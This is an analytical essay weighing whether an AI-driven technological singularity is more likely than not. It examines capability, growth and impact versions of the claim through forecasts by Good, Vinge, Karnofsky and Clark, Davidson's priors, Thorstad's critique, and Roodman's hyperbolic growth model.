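# Is an AI-Driven Singularity More Likely Than Not? The Claim and the Evidence

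## What the claim says and what it would take to pass fifty percent

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence speeds up technical progress so much that past rates of change are no longer useful for predicting future ones. Some researchers, company leaders and writers think this will probably happen, and a few think it has begun. Many economists expect much less dramatic change. The two groups disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "singularity" means, and often neither specifies a date.

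The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. It takes up a few sentences of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which is mostly about how groups of brain cells might produce thought. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge helped keep it in circulation by quoting it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The argument doesn't rule out that improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, and people still disagree about whether they would.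 Good also made the fifty-percent claim when he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Vinge's essay did much to make "singularity" the usual name. John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, in a conversation recorded by Stanislaw Ulam, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential, whether it came from computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology. After that, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. He also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, leaving very powerful machines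 that never "woke up".

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well defined, often because it goes to infinity. An economy that doubles every twenty years grows exponentially but is still finite at every date. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with the level reached, so output becomes infinite in a finite time. If the first doubling takes twenty years, the next ten, the next five, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into forty years. No real economy can do that, and Growiec and Prettner (2026) rule it out on physical grounds in *The Economics of p(doom)*, though they think a strong acceleration is possible. Applied to a real economy, then, "singularity" means a rapid break with past rates of change.

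### Three versions of the claim

In the capability version, accelerating AI research soon yields systems that beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This version is closest to Good's idea. The growth version requires world output to grow at least ten times faster than it does now. Writers usually set the threshold at 30% a year and call anything above it explosive growth. In the impact version, AI changes society about as much as agriculture or industry did, regardless of how the change appears in GDP.

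The growth version is a strong claim, as doubling times show. In early 2026 the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow 3.3% that year, as a moderator recalled in a panel transcript from the Milken Institute (2026). By the time of the panel, a war had made that forecast look optimistic. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 10% it doubles in 7.3 years, and at 30% in 2.6. (The doubling time is ln 2 divided by ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate.) At 30% growth, the economy would be nearly five times as large by the time a newborn started school at six.

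Now suppose that by 2035 AI beats the best human experts at every kind of desk work, and world growth rises to 4%. The capability version is then true, but the growth version is false by a wide margin, since output takes about 18 years to double at 4%. This case is plausible because total output may depend on weak links, tasks that hold everything back however productive the other tasks become. Building power stations and running clinical trials may be examples. Adoption also takes time. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) summarises an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters. In it, economists pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers. Such technologies can take decades to affect measured productivity.

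The impact version can also hold without the growth version. The Industrial Revolution, the yardstick for impact, would fail the 30% test because the world economy grew by a few percent a year at most while industry remade society. Something similar may be happening on a small scale now. In his newsletter *Import AI 459*, Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a paper in which economists find that the American "AI economy" is growing at about 2,000% a year and try to explain why this is so hard to see in GDP (Clark, 2026).

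Explosive growth is also conceivable without superhuman AI. Machines no better than an ordinary worker, but cheap to copy, could multiply the workforce as fast as factories turned out chips. Either the capability version or the growth version could therefore be the more likely one. Sustained growth at 30% would almost certainly transform society, though, so anyone who gives the growth version some probability should give the impact version at least as much.

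Definitions in the literature tend to mix the versions of the claim. Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI by its ability to "perform every economically valuable task better than humans". They then explain it by its impact, as AI that brings "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution", a 2016 phrase from Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. They think economic growth could rise towards 20–30% a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware. Nearly all of that range is below the usual threshold for an explosion, though most people would call such growth explosive.

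### Karnofsky's estimate and Clark's lecture

Karnofsky has also given one of the plainest statements that the transition is more likely than not. In *AI Timelines* (September 2021), he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He meant "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", so the two-thirds estimate is for the impact version of the claim. His companion piece, *Forecasting transformative AI*, focuses more specifically on systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, which brings the estimate closer to the capability version.

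He based these numbers on a survey of AI researchers, on estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and on studies of economic history and past forecasts. Open Philanthropy had produced many of those reports itself. An outside exercise, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, found his probabilities reasonable in light of the reports. This supports his reading of the reports but doesn't show that the reports are right. Karnofsky has since moved to Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

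Clark went further in a lecture at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. "The singularity is here," he told the economists and bankers, in a text that Clark (2026) published two days later in *Import AI 477*. He meant that AI had begun to speed up science and technology as a whole, to the point where people would struggle to keep up. His evidence included the output of Anthropic's own researchers, who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He also cited core insights that AI had supplied for solving long-standing problems in mathematics, viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely.

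This is nearly all evidence about capability. Clark was more modest about growth than in his headline claim. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) reports that he cited an internal Anthropic model in which US output rises from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, and admitted that the number "sounds very outlandish". That figure matches the most extreme of the company's scenarios in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) and implies growth of about 9% a year. At 30% a year, US output would pass $88 trillion over the same four years. The growth version of the claim would therefore still be false even if Clark's number came true.

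Clark quoted Vinge, but it is also doubtful that he had announced a singularity in Vinge's sense. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts AI-assisted Nobel discovery within a year* (2026) reported that in May he had put the chance that AI would be capable of fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, so he presumably thought this had not happened yet. Clark is also hardly a neutral witness. When he published the lecture, he described himself as both a narrator of events in AI and an agent behind them.

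### By when

"More likely than not" means little without a date. If the event has the same chance p of happening every year, its chance of happening within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This reaches 50% in 30 years if the yearly chance is 2.3%, and by 2100 if it is 0.93%. Someone who puts the yearly chance below 1% may therefore be committed, perhaps without noticing, to a better than even chance this century.

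A constant rate is a simplification that few forecasters believe. Karnofsky's three figures imply a yearly chance of roughly 0.7% up to 2036, 2.4% from then until 2060, and 1% for the rest of the century. His probability was therefore below fifty percent for 2036 and above it for 2100.

Estimates for the same date also differ. Clark gives 60%, while Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a bit below 30% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. The Redwood figure had been around 15% not long before, and its author calls it unstable. Many statements give no number. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* complains that the company's "we expect" sounds like a probability above one half but doesn't make clear what probability Anthropic has in mind. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, still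 called the singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future, but the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability of only 0.3.

### Multiplying the steps

A common way to estimate the probability is to break the claim into steps. For example, capable AI has to arrive, progress then has to become self-reinforcing, and the result has to spread through the whole economy. If each step has a probability of 0.8, the probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. If each has a probability of 0.7, the result is 0.34. A person can therefore think every step likely and still think the conclusion unlikely. If the steps are equally probable, each needs a probability of about 0.79 for the conclusion to reach even odds. The first two steps alone are close to the capability version of the claim, and their combined probability is 0.64 or 0.49.

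Karnofsky built a chain of this kind on his two-thirds estimate. If transformative AI comes this century, he gave at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. Given that, he gave at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them would be able to found a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a minimum of one in six. He started at two-thirds but rated the final conclusion at only 15–30%.

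His "if" and "given that" matter because each step's probability should be its probability once the earlier steps have happened. People who judge the steps separately tend to forget this. One unknown fact can affect the probability of several steps. *My AI Opinions*, an essay of June 2026, gives the example of a shortage of computing power or a basic limit in current methods, either of which could delay human-level AI and also lengthen the gap between human-level and superhuman AI. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress is easy, in which case each step has a probability of 0.95, or hard, in which case each has 0.45. Every step then averages 0.70, and multiplying the averages gives 0.34, as before. But the correct probability that all three steps happen is the average of 0.95³ and 0.45³, which is 0.47.

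A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. AI that never speeds up its own development might still transform the economy over some decades. If each step in the chain has a probability of 0.8, and this slower transformation has an even chance of happening when capable AI arrives but self-reinforcing progress does not, the slower route adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08, for a total of 0.59. Vinge considered the range of projects that might lead to a singularity one of the best reasons to expect it, and *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* cites psychological research to argue that people underestimate outcomes that many paths lead to. This reasoning is sound, but it is weaker if the paths share obstacles. Three independent routes with a 0.3 chance each give a 0.66 chance that at least one succeeds, but if all three depend on the same breakthrough, the combined chance may be no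 higher than 0.3.

### How much evidence it takes

Instead of building a probability out of steps, one can start with a rough probability and let evidence move it. The starting point is the prior probability, and the tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. A prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of 19 to reach even odds, and slightly more to pass them. Reaching even odds takes a ratio of 4 from a prior of 20%, and 99 from a prior of 1%. Much therefore depends on how heavy a burden of proof the claim should carry at the outset. Strong enough evidence can raise any prior above zero past 50%. Good, who was a Bayesian, applied similar reasoning to the existence of God. According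 to Gizmodo, he gave it a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data.

Impressive evidence can have a likelihood ratio close to one. If an AI system proves a famous theorem, that may be much more probable in a world heading for superhuman AI than in one that is not, but about equally probable in worlds with 4% and 30% growth. The proof would then support the capability version, but it would do little for the growth version except by making superhuman AI more likely. Several years of excellent AI and ordinary productivity figures would have a ratio below one for explosive growth soon, so they would count against it.

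It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose we observe better test scores, rising revenue at AI companies, higher share prices, more investment and more optimistic researchers, and each of these, taken alone, is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the five observations were independent, their ratios would multiply to 32 and raise a 5% prior to 63%. But investors and researchers read the test scores too. If the other four observations follow from the better scores whether or not the claim is true, the combined ratio is 2, and the probability rises to just under 10%.

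## How likely the event is before looking at today's AI

One way to get a prior probability for the claim is to ignore how AI works and ask only how long people have been trying to build it. Tom Davidson did this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on what he called semi-informative priors. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and has since learned only how much research is being done and that nobody has succeeded. He defined success as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This is close to the capability version of the claim, but achieving it would not settle whether the growth version is true.

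### Why Laplace's rule is too generous

The simplest tool is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Someone who knows only that it rose on each of the last n days should put the probability at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By the same reasoning, after n failures in a row, the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 70 years without AGI, that is 1 in 72 for the coming year, and compounding it gives 51% by 2100, so the fifty-percent claim would follow from almost no information.

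But the rule gives a 1 in 2 chance of success on the first attempt, so the observer in 1956 would have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on how long an attempt is assumed to last, falling to 83% if it lasts two years and rising to 99% if it lasts a month. Seventy years of failure reduce the initial optimism but don't remove it, so the 51% is too high as well.

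Davidson kept the form of the rule and made four of its assumptions adjustable. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, and reflects how hard the problem looked at the outset. The number of virtual successes measures how firmly one holds that opinion. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 with one virtual success amounts to pretending that one had already watched 300 attempts, of which one worked. With ten virtual successes, the imaginary record is ten successes in 3,000 attempts, and real failures change it much less. The start date settles which failures count, and the definition of a trial settles what counts as one attempt. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there are v virtual successes and n attempts have failed, then

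chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, with one virtual success and one trial a year since 1956. The 300 virtual attempts and 70 real failures make 370 attempts with one success, so the chance of AGI next year is 1 in 370. If next year fails too, the chance drops to 1 in 371, and so on. The probability that all 74 years up to 2100 fail is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 442/443, which cancels to 369/443, or about 0.83. The chance of AGI by 2100 is therefore about 17%.

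Other first-trial probabilities give very different answers:

| First-trial probability | Chance next year | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 51% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 6% |

If each calendar year is one trial, the first-trial probability would have to be 1 in 5 to reach even odds by 2100 this way. That would have implied, in 1956, an even chance of AGI by 1960, so no reasonable first-trial probability puts the odds by 2100 above fifty percent.

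Davidson chose 1 in 300 a year from comparable cases. He listed 11 successes of ambitious scientific and engineering fields, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for fields that failed and so weren't on the list, he estimated a 25% chance of success within a century, or 1 in 300 a year. An open mathematical conjecture has a higher chance of being resolved, about 1 in 170 a year, but he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. He called all these arguments "fairly weak" and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year reasonable.

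The start date matters less than one might expect. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the chance of the event by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. The chance by 2036 then falls to 0.2% if every ancient year counts in full, but it is still about 3% if each year counts in proportion to its technological progress.

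The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in all the AI research ever done, or in the computing power behind the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain a large share of all trials. With his central first-trial probability, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if trials are calendar years, 8% if they are increases in research, and 15% if they are increases in computing power. Computing power has grown very fast for several years since 2021, so many of those trials have already taken place without producing AGI in Davidson's sense.

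His central estimates for AGI are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100. They weight the three definitions equally and reserve some probability for AGI being impossible. Even the top of that range is well below one half, but the gap is modest. Reaching even odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 for the 2100 estimate and about 11.5 for the 2036 estimate. The prior for the growth version is lower. If AGI that arrived by 2100 had an even chance of producing explosive growth by then, that prior would be about 10%, and reaching even odds would take a ratio of 9.

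Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close researchers were to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because AI then was nowhere near AGI. AI has improved so much since that the omission may now make them too low.

### Thorstad's case for a heavier burden

The philosopher David Thorstad argues for a much lower starting probability in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that an intelligence explosion would then make it orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

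Thorstad cites the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that machines doing the research would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems themselves. A single bottleneck can also limit the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the rest can't be reduced, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Physical limits are another obstacle, since circuits overheat, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

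Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, so the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence restates Bayes' rule. A separate argument has to show that the prior is low. His best argument for this is that accelerating growth tends to stop. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model in which world population became infinite in 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected population to level off at around 11 billion. But growth stops because ideas run out, bottlenecks limit it and resources are finite, so anyone who sets a low prior for those reasons and then lowers the probability again for the same reasons counts them twice.

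Thorstad's obstacles also bear more on how far an intelligence explosion could go than on whether one could start. He accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes AI "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The capability version may require no more progress than that. Thorstad is arguing against something closer to a machine that exceeds the cleverest human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse, a standard he takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. One can share his doubts about such a machine and still accept Davidson's 20% for AGI. He also sets aside weaker economic claims, which he thinks "merit serious consideration", so his paper has little bearing on the growth version.

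The argument about linear gains is the least convincing. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating the same opponent by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in those odds, and nobody knows which is the better measure of intelligence.

Thorstad is more convincing when he examines his opponents' arguments. Chalmers supported the idea that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad points out that a single observation from the very start of computing can't show that this pattern lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom inferred from the steady improvement of computer chips that machines get easier to improve as they get better. Thorstad replies that chipmakers kept up the pace only by greatly increasing their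 research effort. These are good objections to arguments from 2010 and 2014, but they don't settle whether evidence from the 2020s could support the same conclusions.

### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky addressed this kind of doubt in 2021. He admitted that his own first reaction to such forecasts was that they were too wild to be likely, and he tried to work out what justifies that reaction. He thought there is usually a simple way of looking at a claim that seems too wild that makes it very improbable. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google is one of perhaps millions with startups. He then looked at transformative AI in several such ways.

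The harshest of them concerns Karnofsky's claim that this may be the most important century in history. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, so the prior probability that any given one is the most important is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky replied that people alive now would be among the very earliest humans, and that the founding of a galaxy-wide civilisation, if it happens, could well come early. He thought 1 in 1,000 was a fairer prior for a given century, which he reckoned was still about a hundred times too low to support his conclusion. He made up part of the difference by citing ways in which the present is unusual, such as the world economy having grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. The objection is much weaker against the impact version of the claim, because AI could change society as much as industrialisation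 did without making this the most important century of all time.

Karnofsky also compared his own probabilities with Davidson's, found Davidson's lower, "but not much lower", and concluded that no enormous burden of proof remained. This is fair for 2036, since going from Davidson's 8% to Karnofsky's 10% requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. But going from 13% to 50% for 2060 requires a ratio of 6.7, and going from 20% to two-thirds for 2100 requires a ratio of 8. Good evidence could be that strong, but providing it is a real burden, and Karnofsky's case for 2060 and 2100 depends on the evidence about AI itself.

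### The choice of comparison

These priors differ so much because each is based on a different reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. The facts don't determine which reference class to use.

If the claim belongs with prophecies that the world is about to change beyond recognition, its starting probability is close to zero, because almost none of those prophecies have come true. Karnofsky himself grants that most people who have claimed enormous stakes for their cause must have been wrong. In *Beware the AI Prophets*, an episode of the podcast The Maybe, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz describes executives' predictions about AI as commands in disguise, which come true if enough people believe them, buy the product and reorganise their companies. Her account is a good reason to distrust the executives, but it is also a reason not to apply the prophecies'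 success rate to their predictions, because a prediction that helps to bring itself about is more likely to come true than an ordinary prophecy.

Growth revolutions are an equally natural reference class, and there have been about two of them, agriculture and industry. Two in 10,000 years is 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 1.5% for the years to 2100. Davidson instead made the chance of such an event in any year proportional to that year's technological progress. From the same two events he got about 1 in 130 a year for modern times, which gives 43% by 2100 if the rate stays constant. He treated this estimate as an upper bound for AGI, because the next revolution might come from something else. With only two cases, the way we measure time can change the estimate nearly thirtyfold.

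There is better data for new technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The investigation found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least a century. Many were in trends too irregular to forecast well. Only 14 were both larger than a century and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

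*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. Over about a thousand years, explosives became roughly four times as powerful for their weight. The first nuclear weapons were then over two thousand times more powerful by the same measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cut the time for a short message from more than a week to a few hours at most, though a long letter would still have arrived sooner by ship. The paper found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

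The 32% is an upper bound, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It also covers whole histories, some of them thousands of years long. The average trend had about 0.001 large, clear jumps per year, or roughly 7% over the 74 years to 2100. *a prior for technological discontinuities* is a cruder check, which found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies (24%). If a third of those would pass the stricter test, as its author supposes, the share is 8%.

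Jumps in single technologies are uncommon but not unheard of, but a singularity-style transition is a different kind of event. Nuclear weapons transformed explosives without making the world economy grow ten times faster, and an economy can speed up enormously without a jump in any one measure. Jumps that began a period of faster progress are more relevant. After a new class of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.4 before.

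Ships provide the opposite example. The size of the British navy's largest warships followed a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s if it had continued. Shortly before then, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and Grace reports that no one seems to have built a larger ship for about forty years.

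### Whether the arguments are too weak to matter

If the choice of prior is this open, a long debate may leave people's views unchanged. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (August 2026), written by a sceptic about explosive growth, argues this. It cites a forecasting tournament that rewarded participants for understanding the other side's arguments but brought AI experts and superforecasters no closer together, and it concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. For example, a recent economic model produces runaway growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it gives no grounds for expecting one over the other. People therefore keep their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

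Failure to converge is poor evidence for this, however. Suppose one person starts at 5% and another at 25%, and both see strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 19. They end up at 50% and 86%. Both changed their minds a great deal, yet the gap between them grew from 20 percentage points to 36. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio between their odds stays the same however strong the evidence is. Little movement on either side would suggest weak arguments. The tournament fits that pattern better, since the experts' estimates didn't move and the superforecasters became somewhat more sceptical.

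Even then, the arguments may seem weak only because the two sides read them differently. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. News of more capable AI hardly changes the growth forecast of someone who takes them seriously, while someone who expects AI to overcome them will treat the same news as strong evidence for explosive growth. Even if a belief in weak links is itself a starting belief, it is about how production works, and economists can test it. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) likewise traces the gap between forecasts to three assumptions, each with predictions that can already be tested.

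The Asterisk essay is about growth, and its thesis fits the capability version less well. Redwood Research roughly doubled its estimate for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 within a short time, which suggests that evidence can move people. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction in which people expect AI to go from the speed and scale they expect. A sceptic can come to accept the direction and still doubt the speed, and explosive growth depends heavily on speed.

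In the same month, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, according to the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person bet $240,000 that it won't. At those odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the probability is above 20% and Moll's side if it is below, so the two sides' estimates could in principle be as close as 21% and 19%. Nobody had to think explosive growth was more likely than not to take the bet. But money is worth less to people who have just become much richer, so MacAskill's side may have wanted a probability well above 20% before accepting.

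## What the long record of economic growth suggests

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the average doubling between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 took about 1,800 years. Over a span that long, the steady growth of recent decades looks like an exception to a normal pattern of acceleration. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a single equation to estimates of world output over twelve thousand years and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output. The model uses no information about AI, so it is relevant to the growth version of the claim but hardly at all to the capability version.

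### More people, more ideas

The reasoning behind the equation comes largely from the economist Michael Kremer. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) assumes that technology improves faster in a larger population, because more people have more ideas and everyone can use the same idea at once. It also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that better technology raises incomes only temporarily, because population grows until incomes are back near subsistence. Population therefore rises in step with technology, so doubling the population doubles the growth rates of both.

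Kremer found support for this in population estimates going back a million years. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is valuable because it doesn't depend on the shape of a single curve for world population.

The economist Robin Hanson saw jumps in growth rather than the smooth acceleration Kremer saw. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides the past into three modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern holds, a new mode could appear within a century and double output in days. By Roodman's figures, output has grown about 185-fold since 1700, so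 the industrial mode may be near its end. But Hanson had only two transitions to learn from, and he said they support this forecast only weakly.

### Why the equation reaches infinity

Kremer's model and Roodman's both come down to one equation. If Y is the size of the economy (or of the population, for Kremer) and a and b are constants, then

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is above zero, it is hyperbolic and speeds up as the economy gets larger. Kremer's reasoning implies that b is 1. To find out when output becomes infinite, collect the Y terms on one side and integrate from today's output, Y₀:

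1/Y^b = 1/Y₀^b − abt

The right-hand side shrinks by the same amount every year, and when it reaches zero, Y is infinite. That happens when t = 1/(abY₀^b). Since aY₀^b is today's growth rate,

years until infinite output = 1 / (b × today's growth rate)

With growth of 3% and b = 0.5, the singularity is 1/0.015, or about 67, years away. The first doubling takes nearly 20 years, the second 14 and the third 10. Growth passes 30% about seven years before the singularity, when the economy is a hundred times its starting size. The date is very sensitive to b. It is 33 years away if b is 1 and 333 years away if b is 0.1. At 3% growth, b has to be at least 0.45 for the date to fall before 2100.

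Roodman gives an example of why b might be above zero. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it reinvests enough to double the first three, output doubles, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles as well, output doubles again, to 4. The larger output allows larger additions, so in the next generation every input triples and output rises to 36. A generation later it is 1,764. Growth doesn't accelerate this way in Robert Solow's standard model, but only because Solow assumed that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates that don't depend on the rest of the economy.

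No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must fail before the date it gives. Roodman takes the date as a warning that the pattern of growth is going to change. His equation leaves out how long inventions take to spread, how people respond to changing circumstances, and the limits of energy and natural resources. When he simulated an economy in which growth uses up resources, output shot upwards and then collapsed. He concluded that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could lead to explosive growth or collapse, and that AI is the most plausible cause of explosive growth.

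But the fact that output can't become infinite is a poor argument against explosive growth. In the example with b = 0.5, explosive growth only requires the equation to hold until output has grown a hundredfold, and output has already grown that much since 1820.

### Roodman's estimate

The data and statistics are in a technical paper, Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The series starts with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. These are the average growth rates it implies:

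| Period | World output at the start (billions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | $1.6 | 0.04% |
| 1 to 1500 | $78 | 0.08% |
| 1500 to 1820 | $274 | 0.3% |
| 1820 to 1870 | $741 | 0.8% |
| 1870 to 1913 | $1,128 | 2.1% |
| 1913 to 1950 | $2,767 | 1.8% |
| 1950 to 1970 | $5,318 | 4.9% |
| 1970 to 2019 | $13,751 | 3.5% |

A smooth curve can't allow for plagues, wars or lucky inventions, whose effects last for centuries. Roodman therefore added a random shock to growth at every moment, using mathematics that economists had developed to price stock options. He estimated b at 0.55 and simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. In one he plotted, the economy took off by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

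Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but it remained almost certain. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives an even chance of 30% growth by 2043. If the model were right, the growth version of the singularity would be far more likely than not. The weak point is that these probabilities all assume the equation is correct and will stay correct.

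The date isn't very stable either. Including different observations gives medians from 2041 to 2073. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median was 2031, so adding another 19 years of data moved it 16 years later. An alternative set of historical estimates, also ending in 2000, gave a median of 2022, which has already passed.

The delay occurs because growth has stopped accelerating. At the output level of 1970, Roodman's fitted equation implies growth of about 2.8%, and actual growth was higher. At the output level of 2019, it implies about 7.1%, but actual growth was 2.9%. The IMF's 3.3% forecast for 2026 is still less than half the rate the equation implies. If we put the actual 2019 rate into the formula and keep b at 0.55, the date at which output becomes infinite moves from 2047 to about 2082.

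Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and checking how well it predicted what came next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high. All four values since 1990 were low. Random shocks shouldn't cluster like this, so the model misses something about both the industrial revolution and the present.

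### Whether the early data can support a curve

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, is a long critique of the evidence for hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. But he found almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a single transition fits the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth does.

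His main reason is the quality of the early numbers. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman's population figures up to 1400 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman had to estimate most incomes before 1500 himself by assuming that they rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows income per person falling slightly after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe.

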